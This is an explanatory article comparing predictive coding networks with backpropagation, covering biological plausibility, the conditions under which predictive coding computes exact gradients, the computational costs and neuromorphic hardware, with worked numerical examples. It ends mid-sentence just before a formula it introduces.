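# Predictive coding networks, backpropagation and interpretability: does local learning change what a network learns?

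## What are backpropagation, local learning and predictive coding networks?

Predictive coding networks (PCNs) are artificial neural networks in which each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and both activities and connections change to reduce the prediction errors. The idea comes from neuroscience, where predictive coding is a theory of how the cortex works. In machine learning, it is an alternative to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training deep networks. Backpropagation calculates an error at the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. A PCN has an error at every layer, so each connection can change using signals from the layers it joins.

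Under certain conditions, predictive coding and backpropagation make the same changes to a network's connections. It is still unclear whether the trained networks differ internally, which matters to anyone trying to interpret them. Theorists have studied the changes to the connections extensively, but far fewer people have compared the insides of the trained networks.

### How a layered network learns

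A layered network is a stack of simple units, each holding a number, its activity. Write x_0 for the activities of the input layer (the pixels of an image, say) and x_L for those of the output layer. Each layer after the input computes its activity from the layer before it:

x_l = f(W_l x_(l−1))

Here W_l is a table of weights, one for each connection from layer l−1 to layer l, and f is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. One sweep from input to output is called a forward pass, and the activities it produces are called the feedforward values.

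Training needs a loss, which is a score for how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared distance between the output x_L and the target y, ½‖x_L − y‖². The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Changing every weight by a small step opposite in sign to its entry lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this over many examples.

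The difficulty is getting the entries for weights far from the output, since a weight in layer 1 affects the loss only through everything downstream of it. Backpropagation gets them with the chain rule of calculus, starting from the far end. Let δ_l be the error term of layer l, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's activities. At the output, with the squared loss, δ_L = x_L − y. For every earlier layer,

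δ_l = W_(l+1)ᵀ (s_(l+1) ⊙ δ_(l+1))

where s_(l+1) is the slope of f at each unit of layer l+1, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the raised T means that the same weights now run in the reverse direction. In words, a hidden unit's error is the sum of the errors of the units it feeds, each weighted by the strength of the connection. The gradient for a weight is then the error term at the receiving end, times the slope there, times the activity at the sending end.

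For example, a chain of three linear units might have an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5, a second weight of 2 and a target of 2. The forward pass gives 0.5 at the middle unit and 1 at the output, so the loss is 0.5. The error term is 1 − 2 = −1 at the output and 2 × (−1) = −2 at the middle unit. The gradient is −2 for the first weight and −0.5 for the second, so gradient descent increases both weights, the first by four times as much as the second.

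### Why textbook backpropagation looks wrong for a brain

Objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain go back to the 1980s. The best known is the weight transport problem, which *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) traces to Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989. The Wᵀ in the backward recursion reuses the forward weights. A computer can read one stored table of weights in either direction, but a synapse carries signals only one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that keep matching the forward ones as learning changes them. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), cortex does have more two-way connections than chance would give, but not everywhere, and the two directions do not match precisely in strength or even in sign.

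Exact copies of the forward weights may not be necessary. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, sent the errors back through random weights and found that useful teaching signals still got through several layers. This considerably weakens the objection, but the errors still have to travel back through all the hidden layers, as *Feed-Forward Optimization With Delayed Feedback for Neural Network Training* (2023) points out.

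A separate objection to backpropagation is that its updates are not local. The update for a weight in an early layer depends on the weights and activities of every later layer, whereas real synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they connect. For this reason, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) treats the lack of a local error signal as the main historical criticism. A more recent review, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), likewise calls locality at the synapse the binding biological constraint.

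Timing causes trouble too. Backpropagation has two separate phases, one forward and one backward, and the network must store its forward activities until the errors come back to meet them. A layer also cannot compute its update until the layers after it have computed their errors, a dependency that *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes as backward locking and sets against the parallel processing of biological networks. (Neurons also communicate in spikes, which have no obvious derivative, although Whittington and Bogacz report that others have since extended backpropagation to spiking units.)

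All this counts against the textbook algorithm, but it doesn't rule out the brain doing something similar. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, still defend the hypothesis that cortex implements some form of backpropagation. They reason that neurons responding to a mismatch between expected and actual stimuli have been found in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and that a cortex with error neurons should arguably use them to the full. They present this as an application of Occam's razor, which is about right, but finding error signals doesn't establish that cortex uses them for backpropagation.

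### What "local" can mean

People use the word "local" for several different properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, use a strict definition in which the change depends on the activity of the two connected neurons and possibly on a neuromodulator, a chemical that acts on many connections at once.

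Block-local training is a weaker form of local learning. The designer divides the network into blocks of one or more layers and gives each block its own objective. Ordinary backpropagation carries gradients within each block but not between blocks, so a synapse's update may still depend on weights several layers away. A typical version attaches a small classifier to each block and trains the block to help that classifier label the image. *Feed-Forward Optimization With Delayed Feedback for Neural Network Training* credits Nøkland and Eidnes with showing that such local classifiers, together with a loss based on matching similarities between examples, can close the performance gap with backpropagation.

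Local wiring describes which connections exist, not how they change. For example, each unit in a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, connects only to a small patch of the previous layer, yet people routinely train these networks with backpropagation.

Even the strict sense of "local" leaves some room for interpretation. In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2022) observes that backpropagation itself has local updates if feedback connections deliver the gradient to each neuron, because the weight change is then just a product of two quantities present at the synapse. This requires symmetric forward and feedback weights, so the biological implausibility lies in that symmetry instead of in the weight update. It therefore helps to consider separately how a weight changes and how the error reaches the neuron. Whittington and Bogacz's 2017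 criteria make a somewhat similar separation. Besides local plasticity, they require that each neuron compute only from its own weighted inputs, that the network run with little outside control, and that its connectivity look roughly like that of cortex.

### Building a predictive coding network

Start with the same layers and the same weights as before. The change is that a layer's activity no longer has to equal what the previous layer dictates. Layer l−1 supplies a prediction, f(W_l x_(l−1)), and layer l has an activity x_l that may depart from it. The difference is the prediction error:

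ε_l = x_l − f(W_l x_(l−1))

Add up the squared errors over all layers and halve the sum, and you get the energy:

F = ½ Σ‖ε_l‖²

Training on one example goes as follows. Set the input layer to the data and hold the output layer at the correct label. Run a forward pass to give the hidden layers their starting activities, which makes every error zero except the one at the output. The energy at this moment equals the squared loss of an ordinary network. (Other starting points are possible, but this is the usual one.)

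Next comes the inference phase, in which the weights stay fixed and the hidden activities slide downhill on the energy. As van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*, set it out, each step changes layer l by

Δx_l = −γ (ε_l − W_(l+1)ᵀ (s_(l+1) ⊙ ε_(l+1)))

with γ a small step size. There are two pulls here. One draws the layer toward what the layer before predicts for it, and the other draws it toward whatever would help it predict the layer after. The activities settle where the two balance, and the error that began at the output has by then spread itself through the network.

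Then the weights change, also downhill on the same energy:

ΔW_l = α (s_l ⊙ ε_l) x_(l−1)ᵀ

with α the learning rate. This is error times incoming activity, scaled by the receiving unit's own slope. In many papers, including Whittington and Bogacz's of 2017, the nonlinearity acts on the sending side, and then the slope drops out of the weight update.

With the output of the toy chain held at 2 and γ = 0.1, the middle unit moves from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85, and converges to 0.9. At 0.9, the middle error is 0.4 and the output error is 0.2, and the energy has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. The first weight then increases in proportion to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second in proportion to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, whereas backpropagation gave 2 and 0.5. Both methods increase both weights, but the ratio between the two updates is a little over two to one, compared with four to one in backpropagation. A plain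 PCN therefore needs extra conditions to produce the same updates as backpropagation.

Predictive coding answers only some of the biological objections to backpropagation. Its weight update is strictly local, but its activity update is less so. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, calls the activity update layer-local but not neuron-local, since a unit needs a weighted sum of errors from other units in the next layer in the direction of prediction. The weights in that sum are Wᵀ, as in backpropagation, so the weight transport problem remains. Max and colleagues list weight copying among the problems of the classical model.

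PCNs only partly do away with separate phases for prediction and learning. Whittington and Bogacz argue in their 2019 review that a PCN needs no outside signal to switch between the two, because when the output isn't fixed, the errors decay to zero and so do the weight changes. Max and colleagues still count PCNs among the theories that learn in phases, because in the standard scheme the weights change only after the activities settle. Whittington and Bogacz also concede that the one-to-one pairing of error units with value units (the units that hold the activities) fits poorly with the diffuse wiring of the cortex.

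Settling also takes computing time. If it takes T steps, one weight update takes about T times as long as in backpropagation on ordinary hardware. Van Zwol and colleagues note that all layers could in principle update at once, so the time would not grow with depth. But the first implementation to do this had so much overhead that it was faster only in networks of roughly 128 layers or more. It also updated the weights at every settling step rather than only at the end.

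### Which way the predictions run

In the network just described, predictions run from the data toward the label. This discriminative direction is the newer arrangement, and researchers have proved the results connecting PCNs to backpropagation in this setting.

The older one is generative: high layers predict low layers, and the lowest layer is the sensory input. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) reports that David Mumford proposed such a scheme for the whole cortex in 1992 but did not simulate it. Rao and Ballard then built a model of this kind in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999). In their model, feedback connections from a higher visual area carry predictions of activity in a lower area, and feedforward connections carry up only the residual error. After exposure to natural images, its units developed receptive fields like those of simple cells, the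 neurons in visual cortex that respond to edges and bars.

Some of its error units also showed endstopping. An endstopped neuron fires when a bar ends just outside the region the neuron responds to, and stops firing if the bar extends further. This is hard to explain with a plain stack of feature detectors, because the end of the bar lies outside the region a detector responds to. Prediction errors explain it more easily. The higher layer predicts that the bar continues, so a bar that ends produces an error.

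*Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) gives energies for discriminative and generative PCNs that differ almost only in whether the prediction for a layer comes from the layer below or the layer above. Millidge and colleagues describe an easy and a hard direction for running each network. A discriminative PCN produces a label in one sweep but must settle step by step to produce an image from a label, and the reverse is true of a generative PCN. Performance is generally better in the easy direction. When Oliviers and colleagues trained small PCNs on images of handwritten digits and clothing, the discriminative network classified well, but the images it generated contained almost nothing recognisable of the class. They attribute this to non-uniqueness, meaning that the settling process has many possible end points for the same label.

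(A warning for anyone who goes to the literature: Millidge and colleagues call the generative mode "forward" and the discriminative mode "backward", while van Zwol and colleagues use "forward" for the direction away from the data in both cases.)

The direction matters when interpreting a trained network. When a discriminative PCN is given an input and its output is left free, the energy can fall to zero, and van Zwol and colleagues show that the settled activities then equal the feedforward values. A discriminative PCN at test time is therefore an ordinary feedforward network, and any difference that training made must be in the weights. A generative PCN can't skip the settling process, which determines its activities for each new input.

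### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network's internals to learn what it represents and computes. They look for features, which are properties of the input that a layer's activity encodes, such as a curve at a certain angle or the language of a sentence. They try to decode these features from the activity, often with a linear classifier. Decoding a feature shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the output changes as expected. More ambitious work traces how the weights combine features in one layer into features in the next.

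Superposition is one of the main obstacles to interpreting a network. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions of activity, which works tolerably well when only a few features are present at a time. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and examining the network one neuron at a time gives unclear results.

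Researchers often compare whole layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two layers' representations are from 0 to 1. For each layer, they make a table of how similar the activities are for every pair of inputs. They then center both tables and measure how closely they align. Rotating all the activities in a layer doesn't change the score, so two layers can score 1 even if no neuron in one responds like any neuron in the other.

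Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also works from pairs. It measures how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are in each of two systems, then checks whether the pairs fall in the same order in both. Neuroscientists use it to compare networks with brain recordings because it doesn't require matching individual units. But the order in a network can be much like the order in a brain area even if the network computes its responses quite differently.

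## When does predictive coding compute the same gradients as backpropagation?

A plain PCN changes its weights in much the same direction as backpropagation, but by different amounts. The two calculations are closer than the amounts suggest. When the hidden activities stop moving at the end of the inference phase, the two pulls on each layer cancel, which means that

ε_l = W_(l+1)ᵀ (s_(l+1) ⊙ ε_(l+1))

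This is the backward recursion of backpropagation, with prediction errors in place of error terms. (The signs are opposite, because ε_L is the target minus the prediction while δ_L is the output minus the target. Errors "equal" to those of backpropagation are therefore errors with ε_l = −δ_l, and the weights then change identically.)

Whittington and Bogacz pointed out in 2017 that the two methods are not identical, even though they share a formula. Backpropagation applies the formula to the feedforward values, whereas a PCN applies it to the settled activities, which have moved because the output is held at the target. This changes the slopes, and the output error shrinks as the hidden layers adjust to the target.

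Rosenbaum shows that strict predictive coding, his name for the unmodified method, matches backpropagation exactly only where the gradient is zero. If every settled activity equalled its prediction, the PCN's recursion would give the true gradient, by the chain rule. But then every prediction error would be zero, and the weights wouldn't change.

### A two-weight example

Suppose a network has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, all linear with slope 1. The input is 1, the first weight w1 is 1, the second weight w2 is 2, and the target is 3. The forward pass gives 1 at the hidden unit and 2 at the output. Backpropagation computes an error term of 2 − 3 = −1 at the output and 2 × (−1) = −2 at the hidden unit. With a learning rate of 1, it adds 2 to w1 and 1 to w2.

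In a strict PCN the hidden activity h can change, and the energy is ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − 2h)², which is lowest at h = 1.4. The hidden prediction error is then 0.4 and the output error is 0.2, so w1 changes by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and w2 by 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. These changes differ from backpropagation's in both size and direction. A larger learning rate could make up for the smaller size, but not for the different direction. Backpropagation changes w1 twice as much as w2, while strict predictive coding changes it only about 1.4 times as much, so the two weight updates point about 8 degrees apart.

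Rosenbaum found the same kind of gap in a five-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With more than 100 small steps, the strict updates came close to the gradient in the last two layers but stayed far from it in the first two. More steps don't help, because the activities settle to values that don't produce the gradient.

### Weak output precision

Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 paper gave the first result linking the two methods. The result relies on the general form of predictive coding, in which each layer has a variance for how much noise the model expects there. The energy divides each squared error by this variance. The precision is 1 divided by the variance, and so far every precision has been 1.

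Suppose the output layer has a much larger variance than the others. The output is still fixed at the target, but a mismatch there now adds little energy, so the hidden activities settle near their feedforward values, which are the values backpropagation uses. All the prediction errors shrink by roughly the same factor, so the learning rate has to grow by that factor to compensate. As the output variance grows relative to the others, the weight changes converge to those of backpropagation, however wrong the network's output is.

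In the example, with output precision p, the hidden unit settles at h = (1 + 6p)/(1 + 4p). Dividing the weight changes by p gives 2/(1 + 4p) and (1 + 6p)/(1 + 4p)².

| Output precision p | Settled h | Hidden error before rescaling | Change in w1 | Change in w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.400 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.143 | 0.143 | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 1.019 | 0.019 | 1.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

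The 4 in those formulas is the square of w2, so a network with larger weights needs a smaller precision for the same accuracy.

Whittington and Bogacz also describe two cases that need no adjustment. If the network already predicts the target perfectly, neither method changes the weights. If it predicts the target closely, fixing the output at the target moves the hidden activities only slightly, so the two methods change the weights in similar ways. In a network with one unit per layer, they measured the angle between the two methods' weight changes across a grid of weights. The angle was small near the best weights and larger in some regions away from them. It fell toward zero as the output variance was raised from 1 to 8 and then to 256.

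They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, ten times for each method. The PCN with an output variance of 100 had a learning curve very close to backpropagation's, but the PCN with a variance of 1 also learned well. Every network eventually classified all the training images correctly and got 1.7% to 1.8% of the validation images wrong, so matching the gradient did not improve accuracy on this task.

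Similar accuracy does not necessarily mean that the gradients are similar, though. MNIST is easy, and these networks used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels any steady difference in the size of the updates, so two methods can compute gradients of quite different sizes for each layer and still train about equally well.

Whittington and Bogacz call the limit "more of a theoretical result", because it holds where the error neurons are barely active, and real neurons that communicate in spikes might not encode such small errors reliably. In the example, a precision of 0.01 gives an error signal of 0.019, compared with an activity of about 1. They also object to the assumption that nearly all the noise enters at the output, since images of letters, for example, vary at several levels, from the length and angle of the strokes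 to the colour of the pixels. They conclude that the brain probably doesn't implement backpropagation exactly, and that a PCN in which no variance dominates is a more likely model of cortex.

### Fixed predictions and arbitrary computation graphs

The fixed prediction assumption leaves the precisions alone and freezes the predictions instead. Write x̂_l for the feedforward value of layer l. During the inference phase each prediction stays at its feedforward value, so the prediction error is simply ε_l = x_l − x̂_l. The slopes stay at their feedforward values ŝ_l too, and the output error stays at y − x̂_L however much the hidden layers move. When the activities settle,

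ε_l = W_(l+1)ᵀ (ŝ_(l+1) ⊙ ε_(l+1))

Backpropagation uses these same weights and slopes and starts from the same output error. The errors in the two methods therefore match at the last hidden layer, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first. If the weight update also uses the feedforward activity of the sending layer, the weight changes are the same as in backpropagation.

In the example, the output error stays at 1. It pushes the hidden unit's value up with a force of 2 × 1 = 2, and the value rises until the hidden unit's own error balances this force, at h = 3. The weight changes are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, the same as in backpropagation.

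But h = 3 is an odd value to settle at, because it would predict an output of 6, twice the target. In strict predictive coding the settled activity is a compromise that helps produce the target, whereas under the fixed prediction assumption it is only the earlier activity plus an error. The update for w2 also has to multiply the output error by the hidden unit's earlier activity, 1, because using the current activity would change w2 by 3 instead of 1.

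Freezing the predictions has the practical advantage of working with any loss, because the output error can be set to the derivative of that loss. The strict recursion relies on the squared loss, for which the output error and the derivative of the loss are the same. With other losses, such as cross-entropy (the usual choice for classification), Rosenbaum shows that second derivatives of the loss enter the strict equations and the meaning of the updates becomes unclear.

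*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extends the equivalence beyond layered networks. A computation graph breaks a program into elementary operations, each of which computes one node from its parents. The method gives every node an error unit. At equilibrium, a parent node's error is the sum of its children's errors, each multiplied by the derivative of that child's prediction with respect to the parent. Automatic differentiation, the general form of backpropagation, computes the same sum.

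Millidge and colleagues first tried this on a deliberately awkward function, tan(√(θv)) + sin(v²), with v = 5, θ = 2 and a target of 3. Its graph branches instead of forming a chain of layers. The error units quickly converged to the gradients that standard software computes, even with step sizes as large as 0.5. They then built predictive coding versions of convolutional networks, recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks in which some signals multiply others), and report that these performed as well as backpropagation on harder tasks than MNIST.

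The argument in the July 2020 version of the paper has a gap. It treats the derivative of a node's prediction as the derivative of the node's settled activity. Rosenbaum shows that this generally fails when predictions can change. In the two-weight example, the settled hidden error is 0.4, but it would have to be 2 to match the gradient. Holding the predictions fixed makes the step valid, so the theorem holds as long as this assumption is stated. Rosenbaum credits the fixed prediction assumption to this paper and, in a similar form, to Whittington and Bogacz.

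### Exact gradients in a fixed number of steps

Settling to equilibrium takes many steps. Rosenbaum notes that Millidge and colleagues used 100 to 200 for each weight update in 2020. The weights can be updated after fewer steps.

Song and colleagues proved in 2020 that a fully connected PCN can reproduce backpropagation exactly without waiting for its activities to settle. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Salvatori, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends the method, called zero-divergence inference learning (Z-IL). Z-IL starts the activities at their feedforward values, uses a step size of 1, and changes each layer's weights at the step when the error first reaches that layer. It doesn't freeze the predictions.

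In the example, the only error at the start is the output error of 1, so w2 changes immediately by 1 × 1 = 1. The hidden unit then takes one full step, from 1 to 3. Its error is now 2, and w1 changes by 2 × 1 = 2.

Z-IL depends on updating each weight at the right time. If w2 were updated after the hidden unit's step, the network would be predicting 6, the output error would be −3, and w2 would change by −3 × 3 = −9. Further settling wouldn't fix this, because the example converges only for step sizes below 0.4. With a step size of 1, the hidden activity oscillates more and more widely. Z-IL works because it uses each error as soon as it arrives, before the layers nearer the input have changed, so the sending activities and the predictions are still the feedforward ones.

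Salvatori and colleagues prove the same equality for convolutional networks and for recurrent networks that read a sequence and give one output at the end. Each shared weight collects changes from many image positions in a convolutional network and from many time steps in a recurrent one. They also point out that the approximate results compare only a single weight update, so it was unclear whether small differences would build up over a long training run. With exact equality, a network trained by predictive coding and one trained by backpropagation have the same weights throughout training, apart from rounding, if they start with the same weights and see the same examples in the same order.

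Z-IL is nearly as fast as backpropagation and much faster than a PCN that settles before updating its weights. Salvatori and colleagues measured the average time per weight update across several image and game-playing tasks. For fully connected networks, it was 3.72 milliseconds with backpropagation, 3.81 with Z-IL and 594 with the settling PCN. For convolutional networks, the figures were 8.72, 8.86 and 662.

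Rosenbaum's theorem combines frozen predictions with the step size of 1. Each step of the inference phase then replaces x_l by

x_l − ε_l + W_(l+1)ᵀ (ŝ_(l+1) ⊙ ε_(l+1))

Since ε_l = x_l − x̂_l, the first two terms add up to x̂_l. Subtracting x̂_l to get the new error leaves

new ε_l = W_(l+1)ᵀ (ŝ_(l+1) ⊙ ε_(l+1))

The old error has dropped out, so the new one is just the error passed back from the next layer. The output error is correct from the start. The last hidden layer's error becomes correct one step later, then the error of the layer before it, and so on back to layer 1. Rosenbaum proved that if the activities start at their feedforward values, L iterations with a step size of 1 give the exact gradient in a network of L layers. (His procedure computes each error before updating the activity, so it needs L iterations rather than L − 1.) The theorem covers any differentiable layer and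 any differentiable loss, whereas the earlier proofs assumed a particular form of network. The timing problem also disappears, because with frozen predictions an error stays correct once it becomes correct.

Smaller steps reach the same errors gradually. With a step size of 0.1 and 20 steps, the hidden error in the example reaches 1.76 instead of 2. Rosenbaum used those settings in his first tests of the fixed prediction assumption, and the updates pointed in a similar direction to the gradient but did not match it. With a step size of 1, they matched apart from differences like those between two runs of the same algorithm with the same random seed.

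### Why these results keep appearing

Two years after the computation-graph paper, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, found a simple reason for most of these coincidences. They split a network's energy into an internal part and the loss at the output, multiplied by a factor λ:

E = I + λ × loss

Without a target, the network rests at the minimum of its internal energy. In a PCN, this is the feedforward state, where every prediction error is zero. The internal energy exerts no force on the activities there, so when a target is introduced, the loss supplies the only force and the activities start to move in the direction that reduces it fastest. In a layered network, this applies to each layer's first movement, because movement begins next to the output and reaches one more layer with each step. Once the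 activities have moved, the internal energy pulls them back, and their direction of movement drifts away from the gradient.

Z-IL uses the first movement itself. Whittington and Bogacz's method lets the network settle, but keeps the new resting point so close to the old one that the direction barely changes. Millidge and colleagues call the limit in which the two resting points coincide the infinitesimal inference limit. By expanding the energy around the feedforward state, they find that the error in the gradient grows in proportion to the distance between the resting points, at least while that distance is small. In the example, this proportionality is exact for w1, whose weight change always falls short by four times the distance that h has moved. In small networks with random weights, Millidge and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship for most starting weights, with some curvature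 at larger distances.

As a test, they built a new method that leaves the feedback at full strength and makes λ small. Training a four-layer network on MNIST with λ = 0.01, they found that the cosine similarity between its updates and the true gradients (1 means the same direction) never fell below 0.999. Accuracy was almost identical to that of backpropagation. For a squared loss, though, λ does the same job in the equations as the output precision, so the test confirms Whittington and Bogacz's limit more than it adds a new one. (Millidge and colleagues describe the 2017 result as needing precisions that fall geometrically from layer to layer. The 2017 paper itself changes only the output variance.)

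Their account also covers two older methods, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning. They don't work out the case of the fixed prediction assumption, which doesn't really fit the description of a small departure, since it moves h from 1 to 3 in the example. It gives the right gradients because the slopes, predictions and sending activities all stay at their feedforward values while the activity itself moves away. All the methods calculate the errors at the feedforward state, as backpropagation does, or very near it.

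### The price of exact equality

After his theorem, Rosenbaum observes that with frozen predictions and a step size of 1, the changing activities x_l serve only to compute the errors. Each hidden layer's error stays at zero until one particular iteration, when it jumps to its final value and stops changing. The layer's calculations before and after that iteration are unnecessary, and removing them leaves exactly the backward pass of backpropagation. Rosenbaum therefore calls the algorithm "just backpropagation with extra steps".

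He timed the methods on two convolutional networks. The one for MNIST had about 33,000 weights, and the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 4.6 million.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 s | 58 s |
| Fixed predictions, step size 1, L iterations | 13 s | 300 s |
| Fixed predictions, step size 0.1, 20 iterations | 29 s | 848 s |
| Strict predictive coding, step size 0.1, 20 iterations | 31 s | failed to train |

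On CIFAR-10 the exact version took about five times as long as backpropagation, whereas Salvatori and colleagues report an overhead of only 1% to 2%. This is probably because Rosenbaum's procedure visits every hidden layer on every iteration, although only one error changes. A program that skipped the other layers would do little more work than backpropagation, but only because it would be essentially the same algorithm.

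Umais Zahid, Qinghai Guo and Zafeirios Fountas turn this into a general bound in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*. They observe that current predictive coding algorithms and backpropagation are built from the same operation, multiplying an error by one layer's derivatives. Backpropagation does this once per layer, and the whole calculation takes about as much computation as three forward passes. They prove that none of the predictive coding variants they examine can take less time than backpropagation on the same problem, and their experiments are consistent with this. Parallel computing doesn't obviously avoid this limit, because an error that starts at the output still has to pass through every layer in turn to reach the first one.

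Besides speed, the modified methods have a theoretical drawback. Part of the appeal of predictive coding is that it comes from a theory of inference, in which the brain has a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations and the activities settle on the most probable causes. Rosenbaum notes that the usual derivations from that theory don't produce the fixed prediction assumption, although he leaves open that another derivation might. Zahid and colleagues also say that the modified methods fall outside the probabilistic framework.

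Rosenbaum proves that under the fixed prediction assumption, the precisions of the hidden layers therefore have no effect on the settled weight changes. If the hidden unit in the example has a precision of 10, it settles at 1.2 instead of 3, but its error multiplied by its precision is still 10 × 0.2 = 2. Precision at the output still matters, because it reweights the errors there before they travel back. In strict predictive coding, hidden precisions affect what the network learns, and Whittington and Bogacz's limit depends on this effect.

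The equality results also don't apply to predictive coding in the form that neuroscientists usually mean, because they require the discriminative direction. In the generative direction, the top-down connections can modulate the layers below, which fits what anatomists report about cortex. Zahid and colleagues say that reversing the network to match backpropagation gives up that fit. They also said in 2023 that they knew of no generative PCN with competitive accuracy on standard classification tasks, and that traditional generative PCNs trained on MNIST consistently failed to exceed 80% accuracy.

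### Whether the exact version is still local

Salvatori and colleagues say that Z-IL keeps the biological advantages of predictive coding, including local weight updates and the ability to switch between predicting and learning on its own.

This is true of the formula for the weight change but leaves out when to apply it. Each layer has to update at its own step and ignore the errors at every other step. A year later, four of the five people behind the 2021 proof (Salvatori, Song, Lukasiewicz and Bogacz) co-wrote the infinitesimal-inference paper, which acknowledges that first-step methods typically require a complex set of control signals to specify when the updates should occur. A layer's error is exactly zero until the signal arrives, so its first departure from zero could in principle trigger the update locally, but in a noisy network no error is ever exactly zero.

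The fixed prediction assumption has no timing problem, but it requires memory. While the activities change, the network has to store the old predictions, the old slopes and the old activity of every sending unit. A learning rule is normally local because each synapse uses the current activity of its sending neuron, but here the synapse has to use the stored activity. Textbook backpropagation has the same memory problem, and fixing the predictions doesn't solve the weight transport problem either.

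Rosenbaum's equivalence makes it difficult to call the exact version local without also calling backpropagation local. If some arrangement of neurons could carry out predictive coding with frozen predictions, the same arrangement could carry out backpropagation directly. He therefore asks whether the modified method is any more biologically plausible than backpropagation, and it's hard to see why it would be. Zahid and colleagues conclude more mildly that the gain in locality is unclear, especially compared with newer proposals for making backpropagation itself more plausible.

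Whittington and Bogacz's limit is better in this respect because it needs no stored predictions or schedule, and its weight update remains strictly local. But its gradients never exactly match backpropagation's, and they get closer only as the error signals get weaker. This line of work looks close to a dead end as an explanation of how a brain could do backpropagation, because the conditions that make predictive coding match backpropagation exactly also bring back most of what people found implausible about it.

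Max and colleagues call the result on computation graphs "an important milestone" for the hypothesis that cortex approximates backpropagation. They seem to value it because it puts the errors into the activity of neurons, where an experimenter could look for them. Salvatori and colleagues suggest that backpropagation may happen in the brain as one part of a longer learning process, since Z-IL corresponds to a particular moment in the ordinary training of a PCN. That is a reasonable reading of the mathematics, but supporting it would take evidence that synapses change at that moment and not after the activities have settled.

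### The case for special hardware

All the timings so far come from digital computers that simulate the inference phase one step at a time. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) points out that engineers have spent years optimising backpropagation for such machines, while predictive coding has to spend time on the simulation. Locality might give predictive coding an advantage on neuromorphic hardware (chips designed to work more like networks of neurons), and according to the paper's title, it does.

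This doesn't contradict Zahid and colleagues, whose bound compares algorithms made of the same digital operations. A physical system with the right energy function doesn't need those operations, because it settles to its energy minimum on its own. Millidge and colleagues cite work on equilibrium propagation in analog circuits, which settle this way with a considerable speedup.

A physical system, however, settles to its own equilibrium, which for a PCN is the strict equilibrium. In the example, it would stop at h = 1.4 and change the weights by (0.4, 0.28). Freezing the predictions would require extra storage, and Z-IL would require a clock that stops each layer after exactly one full step. A weak output precision is easier to build, but the circuit would then have to measure an error of 0.019 on an activity of 1 using noisy analog components. So the hardware argument is strongest for predictive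 coding that doesn't try to match the gradient exactly. The 2026 paper also discusses incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights at every settling step and still learns useful behaviour without matching the gradient exactly.

There is also little evidence from hardware. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, considers predictive coding a good candidate for neuromorphic chips because its computations are local, but reports that it had been "only scarcely implemented" on them. One of the few examples it covers reproduced eye-blink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink at a warning signal, with far fewer neurons than other approaches needed.

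Some defenders of predictive coding value it for things that backpropagation can't easily do. In a 2022 survey subtitled *Towards a Future of Deep Learning beyond Backpropagation?*, Millidge and colleagues stress that the same PCN can classify, generate and recall stored patterns, and that its units can be connected in any arrangement. But a network can generate an image from a label, or fill in a missing part of its input, only if its predictions change as its activities change. The fixed prediction assumption holds the predictions constant during the inference phase, so strict predictive coding has these advantages but the version that computes the same gradients as backpropagation doesn't.

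## What does predictive coding compute when it is not made to match backpropagation?

Suppose every precision in a PCN is 1, the predictions are free to change, and the weights change only after the activities have settled, so that nothing holds the network close to backpropagation. In the two-weight example (input 1, weights 1 and 2, target 3), the weights then change by 0.4 and 0.28, compared with 2 and 1 in backpropagation. These changes are still an exact gradient descent step, but on the settled energy instead of the loss. The settled energy is the lowest energy the activities can reach with the current weights.

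For a linear network with a single output, the settled energy has a simple formula, which Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, take as the basis of their theory:

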